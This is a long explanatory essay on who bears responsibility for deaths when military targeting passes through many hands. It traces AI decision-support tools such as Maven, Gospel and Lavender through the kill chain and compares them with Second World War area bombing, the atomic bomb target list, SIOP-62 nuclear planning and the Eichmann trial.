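# Who decides who dies when AI helps choose military targets

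## How a strike is decided, and where AI enters

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, ranking the targets, and matching a weapon or some other action to each. An air strike may involve politicians, planners, intelligence analysts, lawyers, commanders and an aircrew. Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the whole sequence, from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Over the past decade, software has taken on more of this work. It picks out vehicles in drone video, flags people whose recorded habits resemble those of suspected fighters, ranks the results and proposes weapons. American and Israeli officials describe such software as an aid to the people who decide.

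It is harder than it looks to say who decides who dies in a strike. Before a soldier fires, or a weapon fires by itself, other people have already decided which kinds of site the campaign will attack and which building is on that night's list. Public argument about machines and killing has mostly concerned the end of this kill chain, and much of the philosophy of killing also starts from the person who pulls the trigger.

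### One planned strike, step by step

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine manual on targeting, divides the process into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. NATO doctrine uses much the same six. According to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more AI in designating targets, but the 2018 text still gives a detailed picture of who does which job. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners to show how staffs work in practice, rather than how doctrine says they should.

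Suppose the target is a fuel depot that supplies an enemy's air-defense units. In a NATO campaign, the process starts with the North Atlantic Council, where diplomats represent every member state. The Council sets the political aims and limits and approves "target sets", which are broad categories such as air defenses or military supplies. Nobody has mentioned the depot yet. The joint force commander, the officer who runs the campaign, turns the Council's guidance into military objectives, priorities, restrictions on civilian harm and a statement of who may approve what. These choices of aims, target categories, pace and limits make up campaign design. AI does little here so far. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), by two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes its use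 at this level as more an aspiration than a reality, although AI-assisted war games may shape a commander's goals indirectly.

The depot first appears during target development, when intelligence analysts identify, describe and check possible targets so that somebody can propose them for attack. The analysts start with the enemy's whole system, such as an air-defense network of radars, missile batteries, airfields and fuel, and ask which part the rest depends on most. This work can take many months. Ekelhof recommends starting it in peacetime, because NATO states that went to war in the Balkans and Libya ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks.

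Once the depot looks like a promising target, an analyst builds its target folder, an electronic file that explains what the depot does for the enemy and why hitting it would serve the commander's aims. Under one Pentagon manual, discussed in Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, the folder must also include at least a minimal entry on collateral damage and a statement of what intelligence the attack would gain or lose. Other agencies then check the folder.

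AI reached these intelligence staffs first because they had more video than they could analyze. In Ekelhof's account, a single drone feed kept at least three technicians busy, analysts spent 80 percent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing into spreadsheets, and the staffs got through only 10 to 15 percent of the material. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 so that software could detect and label objects in the footage, such as a fuel truck. Other functions followed, including data fusion, which ties that truck to an intercepted call and a satellite picture of the same yard; scoring, which compares a person's recorded behavior with that of suspected fighters and flags a close match; and ranking, which puts the results in order of importance.

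Most public reporting on AI targeting covers three systems. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, combines radar signals, drone and satellite images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used it in that war to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Every US combatant command now has Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), an Israeli system, recommends buildings and other structures in Gaza to an analyst, who may pass them on for attack. Six intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender, an Israeli system that lists people, had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants,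 with a reported error rate of about one in ten. The Israeli army denies that it uses AI to identify militants and says Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Other people then check the analyst's work on the depot. In vetting, they ask whether the intelligence is right and whether the site is still used as the analyst believes. This step should catch outdated information, though it apparently did not before the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. In validation, the staff ask whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A military lawyer advises them but does not make the decision. Aftergood (2016) reported in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* that the Pentagon had written 230 pages of standards for this stage, with a warning in bold type that a lack of diligence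 can have "negative strategic repercussions".

If the depot passes, the staff of the air, land, maritime or special-operations force nominates it for attack. The nomination goes before a board of legal and political advisers, officers from each force and, in an alliance, representatives of the nations taking part. The chief targeteer, the lawyer and the director of operations brief the commander, who sees mostly what they choose to present. The commander can approve the nomination, refuse it, or suspend it if the intelligence is too thin. An approved target joins a prioritized list.

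Specialists called weaponeers then work out what kind of weapon would put the depot out of action, and how many it would take, while colleagues estimate the harm to civilians. Computers did such calculations long before the current wave of AI. Ekelhof mentions one program for weapon effects and another, DCiDE, for collateral damage. Newer tools propose how to match weapons to targets. Maven suggests the unit best placed to strike and a munition for it, and an Israeli program called Fire Factory reportedly assigns targets to aircraft and drafts the schedule. The commander weighs the estimated civilian harm against the expected military advantage, because the law forbids an attack if the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. Finally, someone with the required authority decides that the nominated target may be struck, a step called authorization, and one of the forces is ordered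 to carry out the strike.

The unit that receives the order repeats the earlier checks in finer detail. Its aircrew has a location, a weapon, a time and restrictions, plus whatever its sensors show during the mission. AI can help at this stage too, by tracking a moving target. Engagement is the act of firing, and includes the crew's last chance to hold fire.

After the strike, analysts assess whether the depot burned, whether that weakened the air defenses, and whether the attack was lawful. The view from above can mislead them, and Ekelhof points out that finding civilian harm may require people on the ground. The commander then uses the results to adjust the objectives. Klare reports that Maven can now process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, so assessing one strike leads directly to nominating targets for the next.

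### Strikes decided in minutes

The depot went through the slower process, which American doctrine calls deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, such as a ship that may be carrying a nuclear weapon or an enemy leader whose location an analyst has just discovered. Officers in an operations center work through a shorter sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of diligence in both kinds of targeting, but concede that staff may know less about a fleeting target before they fire. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, so under time pressure a lot depends on what counts as enough.

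An on-call target, as doctrine calls it, combines the two kinds of targeting, because the staff have planned the attack but not its time. Blanchard and Bruun describe an Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a person already marked as a target reaches a given location. Somebody chose that person earlier, perhaps with plenty of time, but after the alert the operators must choose when and where to strike much faster, and their choice determines who else is in the building.

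### Decision support and autonomous weapons

On paper, Maven, the Gospel and Lavender are all decision-support systems, software that gathers data and recommends targets or plans but leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 revision is covered in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It remains autonomous even if an operator watches and can override it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon doesn't have to be sophisticated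 to count as autonomous, and some people include landmines in the category.

The label affects when the user makes the legal judgments. With either kind of system, attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm, and take precautions in attack, which means verifying targets, limiting civilian harm and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Someone using an autonomous weapon makes these judgments before switching it on, and so has to foresee what it will do, while someone using decision support makes them after seeing its output, which raises the legal concern of how far that person may rely on it.

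Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. This duty of legal review clearly covers autonomous weapons, but it is less clear whether it covers software that recommends targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that states should review such software when it is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun find that states have not yet addressed the issue systematically.

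The distinction matters because an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian can kill at once, whereas a misidentification on an analyst's screen kills nobody until a person believes it and acts. The protection depends entirely on how that person uses the interval before acting, which can be very short. A change of setting can also move the same hardware from one category to the other. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. The Gospel does not fire weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that a process built for rapid recommendations can reduce the operator to passive approval, so that the software effectively works as an autonomous weapon. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes passive approval more likely.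 At a Palantir conference in March 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer praised Maven for letting commanders identify a target, settle on a plan and act on it from a single system by clicking on a screen.

The directive's wording makes this easy to overlook. Suppose software proposes forty buildings, an operator clicks on each, and semi-autonomous missiles destroy them. Formally, the operator selected all forty targets. The American standard for how much thought each click requires is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has no agreed definition, according to Just Security. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists it alongside the British formula, "appropriate human oversight", which seems no more exact.

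A House committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to an earlier stage, mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that the software may work too fast for the people who are supposed to check it, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Ekelhof argued in 2018 that the debate should turn from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting, because software that affects which targets reach the approved list, or what the staff see of the battlefield, may matter as much as software that releases a weapon.

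### Four places to look for the decisive choice

If the decisive choice need not be the last one, it could lie at any of four points in the kill chain.

Campaign design comes first and limits every later decision. A depot outside the approved categories never gets a target folder. Ekelhof observes that control over target selection runs from the top down and begins before the formal targeting process does. But a category such as "military supplies" covers hundreds of sites, and the order approving it doesn't settle which of them will be struck or who will be nearby.

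Ekelhof's own candidate is target development, the stage where analysts go from a category of target to a specific address. Some practitioners estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Ekelhof acknowledges that this is a rough guess, and it measures only labor, since a commander can take a minute to reject a folder that ten analysts spent a month preparing. A better reason to focus on this stage is that it produces most of what people later in the process know about a target. AI has also advanced furthest here, so a choice that seems to be the analyst's may partly belong to whoever set the criteria for the list.

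Officially, the commander who authorizes the strike decides. Military hierarchy exists to make a named person responsible for decisions like this one, and the depot is only a proposed target until the commander approves it. How much that approval decides in practice depends on how closely the commander can examine the case and what would happen if the commander refused.

The remaining step is engagement, the focus of most writing on autonomous weapons. The crew carries out the strike with the most recent information, but others chose the target, for reasons the crew may never have seen.

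The people who die may not appear in the paperwork at any of these points. NATO's *AJP-3.9* defines a target broadly, as an area, structure, object, person or group of people. The American definition is narrower and covers an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. Under either definition, a family beside a fuel depot is not a target and has no folder, so it enters the process, if at all, as part of a collateral damage estimate.

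### Five tests

"Decisive" has several meanings, and arguments about who decides tend to slide from one to another. Five tests keep them apart.

1. *Selection.* Does the choice settle which people die? A choice may fix that somebody will die, or roughly how many, and leave the individuals open. It passes to the extent that it narrows the field to particular people, whether or not the chooser knows who they are.
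2. *Difference.* Would a different choice have changed the outcome? The comparison is with what would have happened if this person had chosen otherwise and everyone else had reacted as they really would have. Where a colleague would have nominated the same building an hour later, declining to nominate it saves nobody, unless the people inside would have left by then.
3. *Discretion.* Did the chooser have real discretion? There must be at least two options that orders, rules and time actually left open. An officer with a formal right to refuse, ten seconds per file and a quota to meet has very little.
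4. *Knowledge.* What did the chooser know, or could have known? This covers the facts in front of the person and also the facts that a feasible check would have turned up.
5. *Stopping.* Could the chooser have stopped the strike? Here the concern is the power that remains after the strike is in motion: whether the person could still call it off, and whether the order would have held.

None of these is a test of guilt, because a person can be completely innocent and still determine who dies, and someone who knows everything can be powerless to change the outcome.

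In an invented version of the fuel depot case, a general, who is free to set the terms, orders the destruction of every military fuel depot around a city within three nights, including depots with houses next to them. Software lists thirty. An analyst, who can choose the order of attack but not change the list, schedules ten for the first night. One of the ten is next to the home of a family who plan to leave the next morning. A colonel checks the folders against the general's criteria, finds that all ten meet them, and has to approve. Seconds before release, the crew sees a light go on in the house. The crew is allowed to break off, but a second aircraft is close behind with the same orders. There is no time to radio the colonel, the only person who could recall both aircraft, and the family dies.

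The selection test points to the analyst. The general's order made it likely that some neighbors would die, and the analyst's choice of night determined that it would be this family. The analyst and the general both pass the difference test, since the house would have been empty a night later and a narrower order would have kept the depot off the list. The crew fails it because the second aircraft would have carried out the strike anyway. The general had the most discretion, having written the rule that the others had to apply. Only the crew knew that somebody was at home; the analyst had no way of learning the family's plans. The colonel had the power to stop the strike but no reason to use it.

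The answers would change again if the software had ranked the depots and the analyst had simply accepted its order. The selection test would then identify whoever wrote the ranking rule instead of the analyst, though that person perhaps wrote it a year earlier, without having heard of the depot or the city.

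## How campaign planners chose who would die in city bombing and nuclear war plans

In the invented fuel depot case, a general wrote a rule and other people applied it. Air forces worked this way long before software ranked targets. Historians have the planners' minutes, orders and calculations from the Second World War and the early Cold War, so they can check how much the planners had decided before any crew took off.

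### Britain makes the city the target

In 1940 and 1941, the crews of Bomber Command, the Royal Air Force's heavy bomber arm, mostly failed to find and hit German factories at night. On February 14, 1942, the Air Ministry issued a new directive that made the morale of German civilians, and of industrial workers in particular, the "primary object" of the bombing (quoted in the British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, Webster and Frankland, 1961). The main targets were Essen, Duisburg, Düsseldorf and Cologne, all within range of Gee, a new radio navigation aid. The directive also listed alternative cities, each with the industry that made it important.

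Sir Charles Portal, the head of the Air Force, worried that crews might take the mention of industries literally, so the next day he penciled a note asking the staff to make clear that the aiming points were "the built-up areas, not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories". The note did much to determine who would die, because a bomb aimed at the middle of a residential district kills whoever is at home, rather than dockworkers and some of their neighbors.

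Air Marshal Arthur Harris, who is still associated with this policy, took over Bomber Command eight days after the directive, but the target lists were long and he had a lot of freedom to choose from them. After three poor raids on Essen, he picked Lübeck, a Baltic port. According to the Government of Canada's *The Crucible of War, 1939-1945*, the town was easy to find, poorly defended and full of old timbered houses on narrow streets. Webster and Frankland think planners had listed such a minor town mainly because it would burn easily. Harris sent 234 aircraft on the night of March 28. They destroyed 1,425 buildings and badly damaged another 1,976, over 90 percent of them residential. The raid killed 312 people and left 15,000 homeless.

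Two days after Lübeck, Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann), Churchill's scientific adviser, sent the prime minister a one-page case for the policy, now known as the "dehousing" minute. The sums run like this:

- One ton of bombs on a built-up area demolishes 20 to 40 dwellings and makes 100 to 200 people homeless, judging by German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other places.
- A bomber carries about 3 tons and flies about 14 missions in its lifetime. That makes roughly 40 tons, enough to make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
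- British factories would turn out about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs hit built-up areas, that would be some 200,000 tons.
- Germany's 58 towns of more than 100,000 people held 22 million inhabitants. Most of them, about a third of all Germans, would lose their homes.

Cherwell had little doubt that this "would break the spirit of the people". His minute does not estimate deaths. He came closest to the subject when he remarked that people seem to mind losing their house more than losing friends or even relatives.

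Portal and the air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, found the sums convincing, provided that the factories delivered, the bombers lasted, half the bombs hit and nobody diverted the force to other work. Sir Henry Tizard, another government scientist, was not convinced. He expected 7,000 bombers rather than 10,000, and thought it unsafe to assume that more than a quarter of the bombs would hit their targets. An average life of 14 missions also meant that the Germans would eventually shoot down or wreck every aircraft, so the force would never grow. Tizard's total was about 50,000 tons, a quarter of Cherwell's. He thought this would be "most damaging" but would not decide the war. Cherwell replied that 10,000 was a round figure, chosen partly to spare the prime minister some arithmetic. Webster and Frankland add that, contrary to Cherwell's assumption, forty tons of bombs need not make forty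 times as many people homeless as one ton, presumably because later bombs may land on houses already in ruins.

Other critics disputed the theory of morale. According to the Canadian history, closer study of the raids on Hull and Birmingham found no panic and a production loss of at most 5 percent. The officer who had studied Bristol admitted having been wrong at first to think workers' morale a softer target than factory buildings. The Navy wanted the bombers for the war against submarines, as did Patrick Blackett, a physicist who led research for Coastal Command. Sir John Singleton, a judge, spent a month trying to determine what the bombing would achieve and could not. The argument was about whether the plan would work and what else the aircraft could do. Tizard told Sinclair that there was no fundamental disagreement about the bombing policy.

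The minute helped save area bombing when Churchill might have given the bombers to the Navy, but the directive that started the policy was already six weeks old. On the difference test, Cherwell therefore matters less than the minute's fame suggests, and Portal and Churchill matter more. Even their decision was oddly informal. Churchill had approved a return to full-scale bombing, but the Defence Committee never ruled on the proposal behind the directive, and a month later the Vice-Chiefs of Staff had officially not heard of it.

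The crews affected who died, but mostly by accident. With a Gee fix, they knew only that they were somewhere inside a rough diamond three to four miles long. After a raid on Dortmund, one pilot claimed only that the bombs had landed in Germany. In May, crews sent to Mannheim bombed forest fires instead, and Harris warned that crews who failed like this would keep going back until they did the job properly. So a crew that aimed wide on purpose would have spared people that night, but the city would have stayed on the list. By the tests, the crews had almost no discretion, Harris had a great deal, and for three years Churchill and the cabinet kept the power to stop the campaign.

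Chance also greatly affected how many people died. Freeman Dyson, later a well-known physicist, worked as a civilian analyst at Bomber Command. Dyson (1979), in *Freeman Dyson on the Bombing of Civilians*, puts the German dead at about 400,000, a third of them in two firestorms, at Hamburg and Dresden. Similar forces attacked Berlin sixteen times, trying each time to start a firestorm, and never succeeded. Dyson also recalls that neither the young men aiming at a smudge on a radar screen, nor the officers shuffling papers, nor Dyson calculating probabilities felt personally responsible. His account is good evidence of how the work felt, but they could have had a great deal of responsibility without feeling it.

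### Kyoto comes off the list

Early American discussions of the atomic bomb concerned a military target. The idea of aiming it at a city seems to have taken hold among the scientists at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944, largely for technical reasons related to delivering the weapon and making it work. In April 1945 the Army set up a Target Committee of scientists and air officers, which started by considering sixteen areas of Japan.

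*Target Committee Recommendations* (Derry and Ramsey, 1945) lists the committee's criteria in May. A target had to be important, lie in an urban area more than three miles across, be something blast could damage effectively, and be likely to remain unbombed until August. The members also wanted the greatest psychological effect on Japan, and a first use spectacular enough for the world to recognize the weapon's importance. Tokyo did not qualify because it was already "rubble", according to Government Executive's *The Federal Employees Who Singled Out Hiroshima for Atomic Destruction* (2015). American fire raids were destroying one Japanese city after another, and a city that had escaped them became a better candidate for the atomic bomb.

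Kyoto came first on the list and Hiroshima second. Kyoto had a million residents, and people and industries had moved there from bombed cities. The committee also noted that it was an intellectual center, whose people would be better able to appreciate what had hit them. Historians usually quote that line, but the committee's discussion of the best height for the explosion may have mattered as much to the people on the ground. The blog Restricted Data explains that the height was calculated to destroy as many "light" buildings as possible, which largely meant housing.

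Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, refused to have Kyoto on the target list. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, wanted to keep it there and recalled that Stimson would not change his mind. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Nagasaki took Kyoto's place.

The order that followed in July named Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki. The Air Force was to drop the first bomb on one of them as soon after about August 3 as the weather was clear enough for the crew to see the target, and further bombs as they became ready, without a new order. *Four Days in May*, a study of Stimson's part in the decision, notes that Stimson approved this order personally and that President Truman never signed it or any other order to use the bomb. On August 9 the crew carrying the second bomb flew to Kokura, could not see the city through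 cloud and smoke, and went on to Nagasaki.

Stimson passes the selection test in an unusual way. His veto saved people in Kyoto, but it did not remove a bomb from the plan, so the danger moved to Nagasaki. He had real discretion and knew roughly what the weapon would do to a city, but he could not know that Nagasaki would be bombed, because that depended on visibility over Kokura. The bomber's crew had a little discretion, within a rule for what to do if they couldn't see the target. Truman had the clearest power to stop the bombing and used it after Nagasaki, ordering on August 10 that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval.

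Dyson thinks Stimson's choice was nearly made already. The bombers, bases and trained crews existed, and the American public had largely accepted the fire raids, one of which had killed about as many people in Tokyo as the bomb would in Hiroshima. Anyone who objected to the atomic bomb as simply wrong would have had to object to those raids too. If he is right, the officials who built the bomber fleets years earlier also affected who died, although they could not have known which cities the bombers would burn.

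### The weather pilot

Claude Eatherly, a 26-year-old Air Force major, flew ahead of the Hiroshima bomber on August 6 and reported that the weather over the city was good enough. After the war he forged a check, held up cashiers without taking their money, attempted suicide twice and spent long periods in a military hospital in Waco, Texas. Günther Anders, a philosopher in Vienna, read about him in 1959 and wrote to the hospital. *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962) collects the letters the two men exchanged.

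In his first letter to Eatherly, Anders argued that modern technology can use people, as it had used the crew, "like screws in a machine", in actions whose effects they cannot see or imagine and would reject if they could. Such people become "guiltlessly guilty". Anders refused to console Eatherly by blaming somebody else, and wrote, "You have done it." But he thought nobody could repent of 200,000 deaths as they would of a single injury, so Eatherly's failure to come to terms with them was to be expected, and his struggle showed a working conscience. Anders argued that Truman, who had given Eatherly the signal just as Eatherly had given it to the bomber, was in the same situation or a worse one, yet claimed to feel no pangs of conscience. Eatherly replied that people would have to reconsider handing over responsibility for their actions to a party, a church or the state.

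A writer in The Spectator (1962) thought this kind of philosophy better suited to pulpits than to schools of logic. Robert Jungk, whose foreword to the letters supplies most of Eatherly's life story, wrote as a campaigner against nuclear weapons. Eatherly's crimes and breakdowns may have had causes other than Hiroshima.

Anders's phrase "guiltlessly guilty" is still useful if it means that someone changed who died but failed the tests of discretion, knowledge and stopping. A report of heavy cloud would probably have sent the bomb to Kokura or Nagasaki that day, so Eatherly's message helped select the people who died, much as Stimson's veto had. But Stimson was free to choose and understood the choice. Eatherly's job was to report the weather, and the only alternative was to lie. According to Jungk, Eatherly took part without realizing what the role was. After sending the message, Eatherly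 had no power to stop anything.

### A required level of damage

Fifteen years later, American planners were listing targets for a possible nuclear war. In 1956 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, listed more than 1,100 airfields in the Soviet bloc and targets in 1,200 cities, according to IBTimes UK's *Cold War-era document reveals US plans to nuke 1,200 cities*. In 1960 a joint staff, given four months, merged the services' separate plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP-62, which came into force in April 1961.

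The staff started with categories of targets, including nuclear forces that could strike the United States, other military sites, and industry in cities. They then gave each target an aim point, called a designated ground zero, which could serve several targets close together. Next, they decided how sure they wanted to be of destroying each target. They required 95 percent assurance for targets that directly threatened the United States, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

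This percentage has a large effect on the number of weapons. If each weapon has a chance *p* of arriving and destroying the target, and the weapons fail independently, *n* weapons destroy it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented value of 65 percent for *p*, one weapon gives 65 percent assurance, two give 88 percent and three give 96 percent. Going from 88 to 95 percent therefore takes a third weapon, and if all three arrive, the people nearby suffer three explosions.

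The actual plan assigned more than 1,700 weapons to the forces on alert and aimed two or more at some ground zeros. The National Security Archive notes that a Russian city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton weapons, with about twelve times the explosive power of the 20-kiloton bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Planners expected the full attack to kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland. These totals, which nobody chose, came out of the calculation after the staff had settled the target categories, the required assurance of destruction and the size of the weapons.

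The planners had the most discretion over who would die, because they could change any of these inputs. They also knew how many deaths to expect, since they had produced the casualty estimates. But they could not start or prevent a war.

The president could order the attack or refuse to, but changing the plan took months of staff work. Eisenhower reportedly said that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", and left it to Kennedy. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, questioned the damage criteria, which he thought were so cautious that they might produce overkill. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, objected to "fantastic" levels of fallout. Yet the National Security Archive (2007) found from declassified histories that the first plan revised under McNamara was still massively destructive. During the Berlin crisis of September 1961, Carl Kaysen, a White House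 adviser, proposed replacing the opening attack with a small surprise strike on the Soviet forces that could reach America. The memo *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) summarizes his proposal. That Kaysen had to design a separate attack suggests that a president could trim little from the existing one at short notice.

The crews had the least power to change the outcome. A bomber crew could obey a recall order or choose to turn back, but a missile crew could do nothing after launch. Planners had assigned extra weapons because some aircraft would crash, get lost or meet Soviet fighters, and those weapons would also make up for a crew that held back out of fear or conscience. On the difference test, one crew's refusal would have made little difference at any target that several weapons covered.

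### "Desk killer"

Adolf Eichmann ran the section for Jewish affairs in the Reich Security Main Office, the headquarters of the Nazi police and security services, and organized the deportation of Jews from across Europe to ghettos and death camps. At his 1961 trial in Jerusalem, the prosecutor, Gideon Hausner, described a new kind of killer, "the kind that exercises his bloody craft behind a desk". The historian David Cesarani quotes the phrase in the Los Angeles Times' *The banality of the 'banality of evil'* and treats it as part of Hausner's effort to blame one man for every crime against the Jews. The German word *Schreibtischtäter* ("desk killer" or "desk murderer") came from Hausner's phrase. The Nuremberg courts had convicted men who took part in Nazi crimes from ministry offices, but according to Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik (2018), nobody in those trials used the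 word.

Many people associate the term "desk murderer" with Hannah Arendt, the philosopher who reported on Adolf Eichmann's trial, although it does not appear in her 1963 essay on the trial. Arendt portrayed Eichmann as a mediocre careerist who never fully understood what his work amounted to, which she called the "banality of evil". Later historians have mostly rejected this portrait. The Jewish Review of Books' *The Banality of Evil* discusses the research of Bettina Stangneth, who found that Eichmann was a practiced actor who played the harmless clerk for the judges.

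Eichmann's defense sounds a little like Anders's letter. In a plea for mercy quoted in Opinio Juris' *Eichmann Called Himself an Instrument* (2016), he asked for a line between the responsible leaders and people "forced to serve as mere instruments". Later legal theories of control through an organization emphasized this idea of a human instrument. The *Eichmann Judgement* (1961) held him responsible for the extermination only from when he knew of Hitler's order, which the judges placed in the summer of 1941. From then on, he knew that the passengers on every train were going to their deaths. The court also found that he had wide discretion within general orders, according to the International Crimes Database's *Attorney General v. Adolf Eichmann*. When a German district chief objected to receiving more deportees in the Lodz ghetto, Eichmann used trickery to get the trains in. Another officer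 might have sent the same trains, and Eichmann could not have canceled the policy, but he clearly meets the tests of selection, discretion and knowledge.

The court also held that in crimes of this size, responsibility generally increases as one moves away from the person who uses the fatal instrument and toward the higher levels of command. Higher-ranking people usually have more control over how many people die and which ones. Distance alone does not make someone more responsible. A railway clerk in Vienna was further from the gas chambers than the camp commandant but less responsible. When sentencing Eichmann, the judges added that sending a train of a thousand people to Auschwitz made him a direct accomplice in a thousand murders.

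Jungk came close to saying that Portal, Cherwell and the SIOP-62 planners belong under the same name as Eichmann. He predicted that history would condemn the planners of nuclear war exactly as it had condemned Hitler. The usual defense is that these planners served lawful governments, pursued a military purpose and did not want to exterminate anybody. The last point is strong. If everyone in Cologne had left the day before a raid, the bombers would still have achieved Cherwell's aim, which was to destroy houses, whereas if every Jew in a town had fled, Eichmann's office would have looked for them elsewhere. Germany could also have ended the bombing by surrendering, but Eichmann's victims could not have saved themselves that way.

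Lawful authority is a weaker defense. Eichmann had orders from a government too, and a government's approval does not make an attack lawful. According to *Area bombing*, on Laurence Rees's history site, the British government would have considered an instruction like the one of February 1942 contrary to international law before the war. The historian Tami Biddle explains in *Morality of British area bombing* that views changed because people believed they were fighting for survival and had to win before they could go back to better rules. That belief explains why decent officials agreed to area bombing, and perhaps excuses some of them, but it is no reason to think that the people in the timbered houses of Lübeck had become legitimate targets.

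In SIOP-62, many of the expected deaths were side effects of attacks on bombers and missiles, though on a scale that is hard to justify by any military gain. David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, reportedly objected that the plan would kill millions of Chinese in a war that China might not be part of. The 1942 city bombing plan, by contrast, could achieve its military purpose only if enough civilians suffered.

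So the term accurately describes the planners' position and how much they controlled, but it misleads if it suggests that they shared Eichmann's aim. The court's point about command can apply to them even if they did not share it. Portal had far more power than any bomber crew over the Ruhr. He knew that what he wrote could move thousands of people into danger, and he was free to write something else.

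## Demands for more targets and faster strikes

The SIOP-62 staff chose how sure they wanted to be of destroying each target, and that determined the number of weapons. A commander can also start by setting a daily number of strikes or a required pace for the campaign, and the staff then have to find enough targets to meet it.

An air force can drop bombs much faster than analysts can prepare target folders. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation based on conversations with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services, reports that the Israeli air force, hitting 100 to 200 targets a day, had nothing of military value left to bomb in Gaza after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. Israel bombed even faster in the war that began in October 2023, starting with a list of targets that analysts had compiled over years. When that list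 ran low, the army turned to the Gospel to keep up the pace, two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post.

Some of the new targets were presumably sites that analysts had missed. A former officer told The Washington Post that software could search satellite pictures for signs of a buried rocket in 30 minutes, a task that had taken people a week. But the army also relaxed its standards. A security official told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars the army did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing, but that now, as the official understood it, any operative's home could be marked. Analysts had needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a match from Lavender. At the start of the war the army cut this to one, and some soldiers attacked people without any. One person involved thought that requiring only one was acceptable in wartime, and objected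 only when units skipped the check entirely.

A staff short of targets can also reuse old ones. The American military keeps a database of thousands of possible targets and assigns an agency to keep each entry current. Officials added hundreds of sites in the weeks before the 2026 war with Iran, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, and three people familiar with American vetting said that older entries may not have been vetted again. That might explain how the school in Minab ended up on the list. New data can be unreliable too. In *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), a Lawfare podcast, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that anyone does much vetting of raw intelligence before it enters AI targeting systems. In his view, there is too much of it, so staff leave the noise in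 and hope that the software will find what matters.

### How many targets the Gospel produced

RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* notes that journalists and the Israeli military agree that AI made target production much faster. Published estimates of how much faster differ widely. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, Aviv Kochavi, who had just retired as head of the Israeli military, recalled that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. The Targeting Directorate, a unit of several hundred people with AI tools, produced 100 a day in the 11-day war of May 2021. Taken literally, that is 730 times as fast. But in December 2022, Kochavi had told a conference that the military now found as many targets in "a month or two" as it once had in a year, according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*. That is 6 to 12 times as fast.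 WYSU's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports an intermediate estimate from Tal Mimran, a lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting. He thinks 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and related systems might produce about 200 in 10 to 12 days, or 50 to 120 times as fast.

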